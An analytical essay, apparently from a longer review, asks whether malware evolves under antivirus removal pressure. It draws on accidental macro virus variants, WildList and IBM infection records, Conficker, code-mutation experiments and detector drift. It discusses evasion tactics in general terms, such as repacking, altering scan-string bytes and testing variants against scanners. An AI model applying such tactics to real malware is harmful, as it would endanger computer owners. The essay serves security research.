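Chess, Bontchev and Muttik describe many accidental variants, but none of them reports one that displaced its parent because scanners had missed it. Iliopoulos and colleagues don't claim this for the CIH variant either. Such a displacement could have gone unrecorded, because infection reports often didn't distinguish between variants. Bontchev complains, for example, that the WildList included Plagiarist without identifying which member of that virus family people had found. If a damaged copy of NPAD had replaced the original in the field, a report listing only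 "NPAD" would have looked the same.

Chess expected accidental evolution to play a minor part, mainly adding to the number of viruses. He thought people would write the most significant new viruses intentionally.

### Counting altered copies as new viruses

The number of new viruses created by accident depends on what counts as a new virus. Under the definition Bontchev gives, two viruses are different if even one bit differs in the parts that they don't vary themselves. A macro virus is a set of macros, so a set with one missing is also a new virus. The definition was this strict because an antivirus program that misidentified a variant could ruin a document while trying to repair it, and because a single byte could separate a very destructive version of a virus from a harmless one.

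One error in Rapi could add three viruses to the list. Its payload macro remains in both reduced forms, so if that macro becomes corrupted in the full form, the reduced forms inherit the damage. Ten such errors would produce thirty new viruses without anyone writing code. Bontchev was annoyed at how quickly this enlarged his scanner's database.

He made an exception for CAP, whose macros could occur in so many combinations that he thought it "plain silly" to treat each as a separate variant. He revised his definition to count them all as one virus. Translation by Office 97 could even reduce the count, because three variants of a virus called Wazzu became identical when translated. So a family with many listed variants had not necessarily changed more than a family with one.

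Virus Bulletin (1997) mentions a list dated 21 July 1997 with 1,201 viral, dropper and Trojan macros (a dropper is a program that installs a virus). The magazine expected the number of known macro viruses to keep growing by 200 to 250 a month and wrote of macro virus writers returning to "business as usual". If Muttik is right about that period, Word's copying errors caused more of the growth than anything else did. Iliopoulos and colleagues write of "thousands" of variants caused by these errors. That seems high for the 1990s, because Bontchev's total of 2,143 in July 1998 also included every Word virus written on purpose.

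Such lists are also a poor basis for measuring selection. If we counted each listed variant as an offspring in the Price equation, NPAD would have about 200 and look very successful, while a virus that infected just as many documents but always copied itself correctly would have none.

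## Infection counts: whether self-altering malware lasted longer

If removal pressure selected for self-alteration, malware that altered itself should have lasted longer or spread further than similar malware that did not. Catalogues of known viruses can't show whether it did, because a virus that never left its author's computer gets an entry just as one that infected thousands of computers does, and copying errors inflated the totals for macro viruses. Testing this requires records of what people found on computers in ordinary use.

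### The WildList

The longest public record of this kind is the WildList, which the antivirus researcher Joe Wells began publishing in July 1993. It names viruses that antivirus specialists in various countries had found in real incidents, and its main section covers those reported by several specialists. Under the rules in The WildList (1995), a report counted only if the specialist had received a sample and positively identified it.

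The list shows which viruses were circulating, but it gives no infection figures. How long a virus stayed on it also depended on the rules for removal. In February 1995, Wells removed viruses that nobody had reported for over a year. In the September 1997 edition of *The WildList*, Wells (1997) asked participants to withdraw their names from a virus they hadn't seen for about a year and a half. By May 1999, Wells (1999) had cut this to about six months. A virus last seen in January 1997 could stay listed until the middle of 1998, while one last seen in January 1999 might be gone by July. If polymorphic viruses were more common in the later years, this change alone would make them seem shorter-lived.

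The reporting was also uneven. Bontchev, in *The WildList—Still Useful?*, objected that participants reported mostly new viruses, and only those that caused problems. Old viruses would therefore seem to die out too early. Reporting only troublesome viruses could also overrepresent polymorphic ones, since customers had more reason to contact an antivirus company about a virus their scanner couldn't handle.

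Testing organisations used the WildList to certify antivirus products, so companies had a strong incentive to detect every virus on it. Virus Bulletin's *The wild WildList* (2007) credits the list with improving detection generally. If so, a virus was more likely to be removed once it was listed.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how long polymorphic and fixed viruses stayed on the list. In *Mapping and understanding extinction patterns for viruses and worms over 15 years*, Wells proposed a study that could have been adapted to do this. He would measure how common a virus was by the number of participants reporting it, and check the results against a monthly table in the magazine Virus Bulletin. His outline doesn't mention polymorphism, so somebody would still have to classify the viruses and compare ones of similar age and type.

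### A study of "mutating" families

Vlachos, Ilioudis and Papanikolaou (2012) conclude in *On the Evolution of Malware Species* that a small percentage of viruses, those able to mutate and adapt, cause most security incidents. This sounds like the result of comparing self-altering malware with other malware. They processed 175 WildList files from July 1993 to June 2010, grouped the entries into families by name, and found that a few families had come to dominate the list.

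| Share of the month's entries | July 1993 | January 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Three largest families | 24% | 41% |
| Five largest families | 29% | 59% |
| Ten largest families | 38% | 77% |

Over the whole period, the top ten account for 48.5% of entries, which is slightly less than most.

Vlachos and colleagues never define "mutate". They say that the top ten families are well known for mutating rapidly, but they didn't examine any code. They also attribute these families' success to well-maintained code and regular releases of improved versions, which suggests that by mutation they mostly mean changes made by the programmers. Chen and Robert had noticed that worms of the early 2000s also appeared in quick series of variants, and took this as a sign that worm writers were coordinating. A family can dominate the list through frequent new versions even if none of its programs alters itself.

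An "incident" in the study is an entry on a monthly list, not an infected computer. A worm with a single version that stays on the list for ten months would get 10 entries, while a worm that infects just as many computers over the same period would get 100 if its author has released ten versions and all of them stay listed. Vlachos and colleagues accept that a worm with one entry might have caused more infections than all the variants of some family. This way of counting is a serious problem for their conclusion, because having many variants both makes a family look as if it mutates and gives it a high count.

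Some of the families are categories of programs that don't necessarily share an origin. "WM" is the prefix for macro viruses written for Word 6 and Word 95, and "VB" is named after the programming language Visual Basic. Antivirus companies used the label Onlinegames, the second-place family, for programs that steal passwords for online games, whoever wrote them. Grouping programs by such labels can make unrelated ones look like one fast-changing lineage.

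A chart of the 97 most-listed names is only weak evidence about whether polymorphism helped viruses last. It includes two polymorphic viruses, One_Half and Virut, so some self-altering viruses did last. But Stoned, an old boot virus without a polymorphic engine, ranks twelfth, far above both, although its name covers several variants.

### Changes in computers as a rival explanation

IBM's figures are better for comparing viruses because they count incidents in a fixed population of several hundred thousand PCs. Whenever a virus got into one of the organisations, staff recorded the date, the place, the virus and the number of PCs and diskettes infected. White and colleagues reasoned that the rate of incidents should be proportional to the number of infections outside the organisations, as long as the organisations didn't become easier or harder to infect. Kephart and White had discussed the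 weaknesses of the main alternative, surveying companies' security staff, in *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?* (1992).

Ten viruses caused over two thirds of the incidents in the year to mid-1995, and most of the hundred or so others turned up only once. White and colleagues attribute the histories of several well-known viruses to changes in the computers they infected.

| Virus | What it infected | Change in computers | What happened |
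|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | Diskettes only | PCs began to start from hard disks | One sighting after 1990 |
| Stoned | Hard disks, and diskettes in drive A | 3.5-inch drives replaced 5.25-inch ones as drive A | Slow decline after 1992 |
| Jerusalem | Program files | Windows became common | Five incidents in 1994, one in the first part of 1995 |
| Form | Hard disks and diskettes of any size | None that hindered it | Became the most common virus |

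None of these explanations depends on a virus's appearance. Stoned began on 5.25-inch diskettes and copied itself only to the diskette in drive A, so it ran out of suitable machines as PCs switched to smaller diskettes, and a polymorphic version would have done the same.

The IBM researchers also made predictions, which are harder to get right than explanations of a past decline. In 1994 they forecast that boot viruses would keep increasing, file viruses would keep declining, and some rare boot viruses would become common. By 1995 two of those rare viruses, AntiEXE and AntiCMOS, were approaching the prevalence of Form.

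Kephart and colleagues continue the account to 1997. Boot viruses also declined steeply, because Windows 95 warned users about most changes to boot sectors and most boot viruses couldn't spread under it. Macro viruses replaced them because people exchanged documents more often than programs. By 1997 the most prevalent virus in the world was Concept, a macro virus that first appeared in 1995, even though scanners could find it with an ordinary scan string. In a 1996 talk, White compared these rises and falls to events in the natural world. Virus Bulletin's conference report, *VB ’96* (1996), mentions his image of "Buffalo Bill Gates" killing off the file viruses.

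Changes in computers and removal pressure partly overlap as causes. When a file virus stopped Windows from starting, the owner had to remove it, so Windows itself raised the virus's removal rate. This effect did not depend on what the virus's code looked like, since a polymorphic virus would presumably have caused the same trouble once it had decrypted itself in memory.

White and colleagues' argument that antivirus software was not the cause depends on scanners having detected all the common viruses. This is a weak point, because an organisation can record only the infections that somebody finds. The figures are therefore likely to understate viruses that evaded scanners. Such a virus probably couldn't have become very common without anyone noticing, though, since users and analysts also found viruses in other ways.

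The move to Windows could also have hidden an advantage of polymorphism. Polymorphic engines were mainly useful for viruses that infect program files, and Windows was eliminating those. In an invented example, 200 viruses are circulating at the start of a period, and we check which are still circulating at the end.

| Type | Polymorphic viruses that survive | Fixed viruses that survive |
|---|---|---|
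| File viruses | 10 of 50 (20%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Boot viruses | 8 of 10 (80%) | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| All viruses | 18 of 60 (30%) | 59 of 140 (42%) |

Polymorphic viruses survive more often than other viruses of the same type, but less often overall, because most of them infect files and file viruses survive less often than other types. A comparison that ignored type would therefore wrongly suggest that polymorphism reduces survival. With a different mix of types, the same comparison could suggest an advantage that didn't exist.

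Even without this complication, it is hard to say how long a fixed virus should have lasted. In a simple epidemic model, a virus either dies out or infects almost every computer, unless its birth and death rates are nearly equal. Many real viruses instead stayed at a low, fairly steady level for years. Kephart and colleagues partly explained this by assuming that people exchanged software mostly within small groups, which lowered the predicted level, but not enough to match the data. So if a polymorphic virus also circulated for years, that alone would not show that its disguise had helped.

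### Conficker and persistence without adaptation

Conficker's authors changed it several times and then stopped. It appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just patched. A version released on 29 December could also spread through infected USB devices and shared folders with weak passwords. Another, in March 2009, made it harder for defenders to cut infected machines off from Conficker's authors. The last update that Asghari and colleagues describe came on 9 April 2009 and installed fake antivirus software. After that, antivirus companies were dealing with a program that got no new versions.

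The infection nevertheless kept growing in many countries, with peaks clustered around the end of 2010. Asghari and colleagues measured this in 62 countries, using records of infected machines contacting the defenders' servers between February 2009 and September 2014. After the peak, infections fell by a roughly constant percentage each week, with a median across countries of about 0.9%. At that rate, infections fall by about 37% a year (e^(−0.009 × 52) ≈ 0.63) and halve in about a year and a half. In the slowest countries they fell by about 23% a year, and in the fastest by more than half.

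Cleaning was slow even though the patch and removal tools were available. In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the main systems it infected, which means owners of infected computers replaced or upgraded them later than other people did. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and that others became infected again soon after cleaning up. At the peak, countries with a high rate of unlicensed software had about 5.5 times as many infections per vulnerable user as countries with a low rate, after adjusting for technological development. This may be because people with pirated copies of Windows often turned off updates.

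Conficker's design also helped it last, since it disabled Windows updates and popular antivirus products. But its developers had built in these defences by 2009, and they worked without further changes. A lineage's persistence is therefore poor evidence that it kept adapting. If a polymorphic virus had lasted for six years, it could have survived because scanners couldn't recognise it or because, as with Conficker, many owners never cleaned their machines.

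Surviving infections are hard to count because defenders' records list internet addresses, not computers. Computers infected with Conficker appeared under 120 million different addresses in 2013, far more than the number of infected machines. In Germany, a home connection typically got a new address every 24 hours, while in the Netherlands it could keep the same one for months. Asghari and colleagues dealt with this by counting addresses hour by hour. DomainTools' *Farsight TXT Record* reports over 700,000 infected addresses in about 2015, nearly seven years after Conficker's discovery.

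Conficker could have lasted much longer in small numbers. A million infections declining by 37% a year would leave about 9,000 after ten years, and a 23% annual decline would leave about 73,000. These extrapolations assume that cleaning and replacement continued at the same pace.

### Malware on devices without antivirus

Antivirus software is rare on routers, cameras and similar devices, most of which run Linux. Malware for these devices can therefore serve as a rough comparison group for Windows malware. If people disguise malware mainly to get past scanners, they should disguise it less often on these devices.

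Device malware such as Mirai seems to have lasted well without much disguise. Few of the files in Cozzi, Vervier and colleagues' family trees of device malware were packed, whereas distributors of Windows malware were repacking it every week or two in 2010. Mozi, a descendant of Mirai, was still active on many machines nearly two years after a takedown.

The difference suggests that removal pressure and disguise are correlated, but not that selection causes the correlation. Malware authors have a good reason to pack a program only if they expect it to face scanners. This guided variation would produce the same difference even if packed and unpacked programs lasted equally long on each kind of machine.

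Windows PCs and connected devices also differ in ways unrelated to antivirus software. Connected devices often have little memory and use many different processors, so it is harder to make a packer that works on all of them. Much of their malware comes from public source code, and people who only recompile it usually produce unpacked programs. Many infections disappear when the owner restarts the device. A bot can return by reinfecting the device through the same weak password, and this form of persistence doesn't depend on the program's appearance.

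The collection may make packing look rarer than it was, because it included only files that at least five scanners had flagged. That was a reasonable way to exclude harmless programs, but it would also have excluded malware disguised well enough to get past nearly all the scanners. A fairer test would follow similar devices before and after their owners installed antivirus software and check whether unpacked malware disappeared faster than packed malware.

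### What antivirus companies count

Antivirus companies publish much larger figures than the WildList or IBM's researchers did, but they can count only what they detect. Suppose two Trojan horses each infect 1,000 computers, and a scanner catches 95% of the plain one's infections and 50% of the self-altering one's. The company will report 950 and 500, so the program that is harder to remove will look less common. If an update later lets the scanner find the other 500, they will look like a sudden outbreak.

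Infection counts also rise when people search harder for viruses. During the Michelangelo scare, computer owners found Stoned about three times as often as Michelangelo.

A monthly count of detections also doesn't show how long the infections lasted. If a Trojan horse infects ten new computers a day and a scanner removes each infection after ten days, about 100 computers are infected at any time. If removal takes 100 days, about 1,000 are. Once the numbers have settled, the scanner reports ten detections a day in both cases, even though infections last ten times as long in the second. To tell the two cases apart, the company would need to know when each infection began.

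Slow reporting became a further problem once malware began to change quickly. Marx and Dessmann (2007), in *The WildList is dead, long live the WildList*, complained that the number of samples was rising and that nobody wanted to report anything. According to the written version of their talk, the list could come out up to three months after the period it covered. A program whose distributor repacked it every 11 days would have gone through about eight versions in that time.

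Counts of distinct malware files are the least useful figures for this question. Vlachos and colleagues quote an antivirus company's count of more than 2.6 million threats, compared with the 821 names they found in 17 years of WildLists. They attribute the gap to experiments and faulty programs that never spread, but repacking must explain much of it too. If a distributor stopped repacking a program, the number of new files would fall sharply even if the program kept infecting as many computers as before.

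## Laboratory tests of whether program code can evolve

Researchers can't tell from infection records how much a virus's appearance helped it last and how much other factors did. In a laboratory, a researcher can start with one program, change it at random and count how many of the changed copies still work. If almost none do, selection has very little to act on, so the results depend heavily on how easily random changes break the code.

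### How much random change a program tolerates

Chess and Nachenberg both expected random changes to break machine code. Agapow (1996), in *Computational Brittleness and the Evolution of Computer Viruses*, tested this expectation indirectly by measuring how similar working programs were to one another. If two programs are very similar, a few changes might turn one into the other. Agapow concluded that programs were far less brittle than people had assumed, and that existing viruses could evolve, although an entirely new virus was still unlikely to arise by chance.

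Similarity between two programs is only indirect evidence that one could evolve into the other. They may differ by just two instructions, but if either change alone stops the program from working, both random changes would have to happen at once. Working programs may also look alike because programmers used the same libraries.

Iliopoulos and colleagues are much more pessimistic about ordinary code. They write that x86 code, which runs on most PCs, tolerates mutations in only a fraction of a percent of its length, and that ideally 10% to 40% of mutations should be neutral, meaning they neither help nor harm the program. They cite *Design of Evolvable Computer Languages* (Ofria, Adami and Collier, 2002) for both figures. Adami worked on both papers, but the 2002 paper's experiments didn't test x86 code, and its text sets no minimum for neutral mutations.

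Ofria and colleagues used Avida, a virtual world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for space. They ran 100 populations of 3,600 programs in each of five made-up programming languages. To measure a program's robustness, they replaced each of its instructions with every other instruction in the language, one at a time, and ran each changed program. For example, a program of 20 instructions in a language of 28 has 20 × 27 = 540 possible single changes. If 54 of the changed programs copy themselves at least as well as the original, its robustness is 10%.

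The hand-written starting program had a robustness of only 0.5%, which the researchers attributed to "clumsy human design". Its descendants became more robust and evolved the ability to do calculations that earned them extra processor time. A population can therefore start with a robustness far below 10% and still evolve.

The same researchers also tried a version of an older language called redcode, in which fewer than 0.3% of mutations were harmless. The 100 populations ran for at least 2,000 generations without adapting significantly. Since 0.3% and 0.5% are so close, something else probably contributed to the difference, possibly how easily a program could grow or shrink. Populations adapted poorly in one of the five Avida languages because changes in length were rare, and Ofria and colleagues compared that language to redcode.

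Ordinary software did much better in *Software mutational robustness* (Schulte, Fry and colleagues, 2013), which tested 22 programs, including web servers, file compressors and simple sorting programs. The researchers copied, deleted or swapped randomly chosen pieces of code, then ran each program's own tests on the result. They changed only code that the tests ran, because the tests could not have detected harm from changes elsewhere. On average, 36.8% of the changed programs passed every test, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%.

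Lenient tests could still have inflated these figures. A sorting program passed 84.8% of the time when the test required only that it run without crashing. With thorough tests, the sorting programs scored between 21% and 30%. Schulte and colleagues examined 35 surviving variants of one sorting program by hand and found that all still sorted correctly, although 12 spaced their output differently. The figures for larger programs are less reliable; an audio encoder scored 22.1% with one set of tests and 72.3% with another.

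Neutral changes could also build up. Starting from another sorting program, the researchers kept adding changes and discarding variants that failed until they had 100 working variants, each 250 changes away from the original. According to the dissertation *Neutral Networks of Real-World Programs and their Application to Automated Software Evolution*, random changes made directly to executable files also often leave them working.

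*Taking the redpill* (Sperl, 2010) provides one rough measurement of how x86 code tolerates the kind of damage a copying error might cause. It analysed a self-copying x86 program that flipped random bits in its copies. After several hundred generations, the program's working code contained 11.5% as many mutations per byte as its padding, the unused bytes where a change does no harm. This suggests that about one in nine mutations to the working code was harmless. The estimate rests on only ten mutations in the working code, but even five would give about 6%, far more than a fraction of a percent.

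### Why the estimates differ

| Test | Random change | What counted as success | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofria and colleagues, redcode | Single mutation | Program copied itself at least as well | Under 0.3% |
| Ofria and colleagues, first Avida program | One instruction replaced | Program copied itself at least as well | 0.5% |
| Sperl, x86 program | Mostly single bits flipped | Descendants kept the mutation | About 11.5% |
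| Schulte and colleagues, compiled instructions | Whole instruction copied, deleted or swapped | Program passed its tests | 39.6% |

These tests measured different things. x86 instructions vary in length, and nothing marks where one ends. A flipped bit can therefore change an instruction's length and cause the processor to misread the instructions after it. Schulte and colleagues rearranged whole instructions, so every instruction in the changed program was still valid.

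Their standard was also easier to meet. A program that runs slightly slower will usually pass its tests, but in Avida it loses to faster competitors and dies out. Many of their programs were large, unlike the small, tightly written viruses that Chess described.

The high figure from Schulte and colleagues is therefore compatible with a much lower one for viruses damaged in copying. It may be more relevant to changes people make to code, since the researchers point out that programmers routinely copy, delete and swap pieces of it. A novice who rearranged a published virus listing might well have produced a working variant by luck.

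A neutral change can later prove useful. Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and generated 5,000 neutral variants of each program without testing for those bugs. In eight of the programs, at least one variant avoided a bug, and the variants avoided 12 of the 55 bugs in total. Similarly, a change that makes no difference to how a virus spreads can become an advantage once a scanner starts looking for the old code.

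### Recovering known variants of Bagle

In *Evolvable Malware* (2009), Noreen, Murtaza and colleagues tried to evolve new versions of Bagle, a worm that spreads by email. They used a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly combines and mutates the better candidates in a population to produce the next generation. They thought theirs was the first experiment on the evolution of computer viruses. They mention a mutation engine that Ludwig proposed in 1993, but describe it as a futuristic idea on which others had done very little work.

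The researchers took apart 15 variants of Bagle and listed 14 features in which they differed, such as the subject line of the worm's emails and the date after which it stopped working. They then compiled the values that each feature could take. Each candidate was a list of settings, with one value for each feature. The algorithm changed only these settings and couldn't damage the code that made the worm spread, so the experiment avoided the problem of brittleness.

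Noreen and colleagues scored each candidate by comparing it with some of the known variants, the training set. A candidate that matched one of these on every feature scored 1. The researchers kept the other variants back as a test set. They argued that if the algorithm produced a variant in the test set, it had achieved evolution, because that variant had played no part in the scoring.

After 500 generations, average scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.96 against training-set variants and from 0.42 to 0.61 against test-set variants. With a larger population, around half of the candidates matched the test set. It isn't clear how close a candidate had to be to count as a match, and some of these matches may have been partial, since average test-set scores were near one half.

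The test set also influenced the experiment through the library, which was supposed to contain every value that Bagle could use, including those in the test set. Suppose a worm has only three features, with 10 possible dates, 8 subject lines and 5 file names. Every variant that the researchers keep back is then one of 400 combinations. If they drew 500 combinations at random, they would have a 71% chance of finding any particular variant without selection.

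With 14 features there are far more combinations, so a random draw would succeed much less often. But the score also helped guide the search. The variants in the two sets were similar because they came from the same family of worms, so a candidate that came to resemble one set would usually resemble the other too. Noreen and colleagues don't compare their algorithm with random draws from the library, which would have shown how much selection contributed.

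The experiment shows that a genetic algorithm can recombine the features of a malware family once a person has identified them. However, the algorithm favoured programs that resemble known malware, which are the ones a scanner removes, so its selection was the opposite of removal pressure. The antivirus product AVG detected 98.98% of the candidates that came from the training set, so the fittest programs in the experiment would have been among the first removed from a protected computer.

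In another test, Symantec's scanner recognised 26.64% of a sample as Bagle, gave 14.46% the name of a virus that was in neither set, and didn't detect the remaining 58.9%. Noreen and colleagues took these results as proof that they had evolved unseen malware. They accepted elsewhere in the paper that they would have to run an unknown candidate to establish that it was malware, but they hadn't done so. An undetected file could be a new working worm or a file that does nothing.

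### Self-copying programs on Windows

Sperl's experiments come much closer to Lewontin's conditions, because his programs copied themselves and passed on their mutations. They ran on an ordinary Windows computer, in a made-up language that a small translator turned into x86 instructions. The language had 49 instructions but 256 possible codes, so several codes could stand for the same instruction. Because of this redundancy, which is similar to that of DNA, some mutations change the code without changing what the program does.

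Each copy inherited the whole file, including the translator's table and the mutation routine, so any part of the file could vary, including its tendency to mutate. Sperl estimated the language's robustness at 42%, compared with 11.5% for the older x86 program. He used a mutation density of 0.092 for the padding in this calculation, but the density he measured in the paper was 0.062, which would raise the estimate to about 62%. His conclusion that the language was more robust holds with either density.

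Selection was weak. The programs competed for processor time and disk space, and Sperl writes that most nonlethal mutations were neutral and spread at random. He also ran "guard" programs that kept the computer stable by removing copies that had crashed or become stuck. Whenever more than 350 programs were running, one guard shut down three quarters of them, so a lineage's survival could easily depend on luck.

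The clearest case of selection came in the first long run. After about a hundred generations, every file that Sperl examined was identical. A mutation had disabled the routine that made mutations, and the affected programs had taken over because they no longer produced broken offspring. Random change and differential survival had spread a new trait, copying without errors, through the population. Self-alteration hinders a program's spread if many of the altered copies don't work, and nothing in this experiment removed programs for looking alike.

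Sperl then added a guard that checked each program with a probability of 1 in 59 per cycle and deleted the clones it found. The chance that it would check at least one program in a cycle was 51% for a group of 42 identical programs, but only about 8% for a group of five. Removal pressure on malware works in roughly the same way, since a program with many identical copies is more likely to reach an antivirus company. This experiment is the closest that either of Sperl's papers comes to testing whether removal favours programs that change.

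With this guard in place, the programs kept mutating. After 400 to 600 generations, by Sperl's guess, 100 randomly chosen files differed from the original program by an average of 192 mutations. All 100 shared 153 of these mutations, so they probably had a fairly recent common ancestor. One lineage had evidently replaced the rest, but this can happen by chance in a small population, so it isn't evidence that the lineage's mutations were useful.

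Many of the mutations were in unused parts of the file. Sperl describes two in parts that were used. One had no effect on the program's behaviour, and the other let programs use three more characters in the names of their copies. The second is functional variation, but it didn't seem to help or harm the programs that had it.

Sperl (2011), in *Imitation of Life*, added other kinds of mutation, such as deleting or moving blocks of code. He also looked for the highest mutation rate that a population could survive. For flipped bits, the limit came when between 85% and 90% of copies contained at least one mutation. Each program could make three copies, so on average at least one in three had to work for the population to keep its size. Only 10% to 15% of copies were unchanged, so some of the mutated ones must have worked too.

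About seven and a half hours into a 12-hour run, some programs began to get past the guard that deleted clones. Sperl took this as a sign that such programs can escape controls very quickly. The escape would be the best laboratory example of random change helping programs to avoid removal, but he never analysed the mutated code, so we don't know whether the changes hid the programs' similarity or worked only because of a fault in this particular guard.

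In another experiment, Sperl gave the programs a long stretch of random code that they didn't run. Mutations switched on parts of it in several programs without breaking them. The longest of these parts had 33 instructions, and another called a Windows function without crashing. This shows that a program written in this language can acquire a fair amount of new code and still work. But Sperl judged all of these changes neutral, so the experiment didn't produce a useful new ability. In 2010 he had said the most important open question was whether such an ability could evolve.

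### Copying errors outside the laboratory

The rarity of copying errors is probably a bigger obstacle to evolution in ordinary viruses than brittleness, which Iliopoulos and colleagues, Agapow and Sperl all treat as the main one. Sperl notes that computers make so few mistakes when they copy files that his programs had to carry their own source of mutations. Almost no virus found in circulation had a mechanism that altered its working code at random.

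Suppose that a virus is 2,000 bytes long, that a scanner detects it by a 20-byte scan string, and that the virus makes a million copies of itself. A random change to one byte has a 1% chance of falling within the string. If 10% of changes are harmless, wherever they fall, then one changed copy in 1,000 both works and escapes the scanner. The error rate determines how many of the million copies are changed, and therefore how many working copies escape.

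| Copies with a random change | Harmless changes | Working copies expected to escape the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40% | 0.04 |
| 9 in 10 | 10% | 900 |

At the lower error rate, the virus would have to make about 100 million copies before one could be expected to escape. Making its code four times as tolerant would cut this to 25 million. An error rate close to the highest that Sperl's programs survived would produce hundreds of escaping copies in the first million. The lower rate is invented, but it shows how even a fairly robust virus could never produce a useful mutation. The macro viruses that survived corruption were an exception, partly because Word made copying errors so often.

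The experiments also left out the scanners and programmers that affected malware in the field. Sperl's guard compared programs with one another, while a real scanner compares them with a list that analysts keep updating. No antivirus company responded to his mutants, although the defences in some later experiments do respond. No programmer improved the mutants either, whereas a virus writer could evade a 20-byte scan string by deliberately changing those bytes, without waiting for millions of copies.

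Malware authors could in theory have reproduced the laboratory conditions outside the lab by releasing a virus that randomly mutates its own code. Iliopoulos and colleagues mention a few attempts at self-evolving malware, including the Windows virus Zellome, and describe them as failures.

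## Arms races in which machines make the changes

Sperl's guard followed a fixed rule, but outside the laboratory both malware and antivirus software change, and for most of malware's history people made the changes. Antivirus makers began to automate theirs in the 1990s. By 2025, some malware writers were using language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to create or rewrite their programs.

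### IBM's digital immune system

Antivirus companies used to take days to respond to a new virus, according to ESJ's *IBM, Symantec Team Automates Anti-Virus Efforts* (1999), which quotes IBM's Steve White calling the industry's old methods "basically manual".

White's colleagues at IBM wanted machines to do this work in minutes. *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers* describes their design, which was modelled on the vertebrate immune system. The system would develop a response to an unknown virus and remember it, and they took care to keep it from attacking legitimate software, the equivalent of an autoimmune disease. IBM's laboratory was already using parts of the system to analyse viruses. *An immune system for cyberspace* (1997) announced a pilot for late that year, and by 1999 IBM had licensed the system to Symantec.

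When a customer's PC found signs of infection, it stripped confidential data from the suspect file and sent the rest, encrypted, to a central computer at IBM. A test machine there ran various decoy programs to lure the virus into infecting them. If any became infected, the system tried to extract a scan string from them, which it then sent back to the customer's PC with instructions for removing the virus. People had designed the procedure but did not have to write the response to each virus.

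The faster an antivirus company responds, the less a virus gains from a new appearance. Suppose an undetected virus doubles every two days. If the company takes ten days to respond, a variant with a new appearance can multiply 32-fold before removal starts. If the company responds within an hour, the variant grows by only about 1.5%. A fast response helps much less against a program that changes again before the response arrives, such as Zlob's downloader, which a server repacked for every request.

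### Learned detectors and drift

Many newer detectors use machine learning. Their makers train them on files labelled as malicious or harmless, and the detector classifies a new file by what it has in common with those examples. No analyst has to choose a scan string, so the detector can sometimes recognise malware that nobody has studied.

A malware classifier becomes less accurate as new malware becomes less like its training examples. Researchers call this change concept drift, which *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) defines as a change over time in the statistical properties of the data. The drift can be abrupt, gradual or recurring, and abrupt drift is the easiest to notice. A company often can't measure the loss of accuracy directly, because it doesn't know which of the new files are malicious.

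Researchers can measure afterwards how well a detector handled changes in malware, but it is easy to overestimate. *DRMD* (2025) gives three rules for a fair test. The training files must be older than the test files, each set of test files must come from a single period, and malware must make up a realistic share of the test files. The first rule prevents a detector from being trained on changes that should be new to it in the test.

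The usual summary of such a test is the area under time, which averages performance over N successive periods:

AUT = (1/(N−1)) × Σ [P(k+1) + P(k)]/2

Here P(k) is the detector's performance in period k, and the sum runs over each pair of neighbouring periods. Suppose a detector scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.65 in four successive months. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.925, 0.85 and 0.725, so the AUT is 0.83. A detector that scored 0.83 every month would get the same result, although the first one is clearly failing by the end.

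A detector's falling score shows that the malware in the test changed, but not why. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) names new functionality, obfuscation and adaptation to different environments as the main sources of drift. Obfuscation is cryptic variation and new functionality is functional variation, and either can lower a detector's accuracy. Accuracy can also fall when no program changes but one family becomes more common than another.

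Drift doesn't require removal either. *Trident* (2026) cites research showing that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning sites and revise them until no scanner detects them. To find selection in these data, we would need to know whether older versions disappeared sooner where people used the detector than where they didn't.

Defenders have only partly automated their side of the arms race. In the most common remedy for drift, experts label a batch of new files and the company retrains the detector on them. *Trident* describes this as effective, but slow and expensive because it depends on experts.

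### A selection experiment with real removal

In *Whetstones*, Luo (2026) tried to build a population of malware under removal pressure that an experimenter controls, which the history of antivirus software lacks. Luo criticises earlier studies of adaptive malware for testing it against one fixed detector in a simulator and calculating a fitness score. In Luo's laboratory, an isolated network of identical virtual machines, the defences actually shut programs down, and the programs' fitness depended on what happened to them.

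All the variants came from one compiled program with a list of settings that determined its behaviour. Noreen and colleagues had also varied settings in their work on Bagle, and this avoided the problem of brittleness in both experiments.

| Test | Defence | What Luo tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Standard detection rules | 12 combinations of variant and defence strength | No alerts and no removals |
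| Second | Active hunting | 9 variants | All removed |
| A later round | Active hunting | 8 variants, three runs each | One survived every run, one survived two of three, six survived none |

Selection could not occur in either of the first two tests. Every variant survived the first, so the covariance between fitness and any trait was zero. Every variant died in the second, so average fitness was zero and the Price equation, which divides by that average, is undefined. Luo makes the same point about the second test and says that later tests adjusted the pressure to a level that some variants might survive. For selection to occur, the pressure must remove some variants and spare others, and here a person found that level.

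In the later round, some variants did survive more often than others. Five of the 24 runs ended in survival, and all five belonged to two variants. If survival had been random across runs, this would happen only about 0.4% of the time, so the settings almost certainly mattered. The best variant survived all three of its runs, but three runs are too few to show how good it was. A variant that survived only 37% of the time would still survive three runs in a row about once in twenty attempts. Each run lasted ten minutes and included one sweep of the machines' files, and Luo says the result doesn't extend beyond a single sweep.

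Surviving longer may also have meant completing fewer tasks. The unmodified control variant recorded 13 tasks before it died, at a median of about three minutes, while the best survivor recorded 10 in ten minutes. Luo's measure of fitness covers survival time, steps, tasks and deaths, but not offspring. In the field, a more active variant might still leave more copies than a less active one, even if it died sooner.

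Luo's boldest claim is that "blind selection" found the successful combination and the malware's author did not design it. This is hard to accept, because Luo had already analysed the detector and identified two properties that could be changed to escape it. Between rounds, Luo let these previously fixed properties vary and drew up a list of eight variants, one of which combined both changes. The defences only determined which of those eight succeeded.

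The winner also did not descend from earlier survivors, since it was, according to Luo, the first fit variant that the experiment produced. The round tested eight designs, much as a distributor might test several versions against a scanner before release. It is good evidence that removal can sort variants by their traits, but it does not show that the variants would have arisen without Luo.

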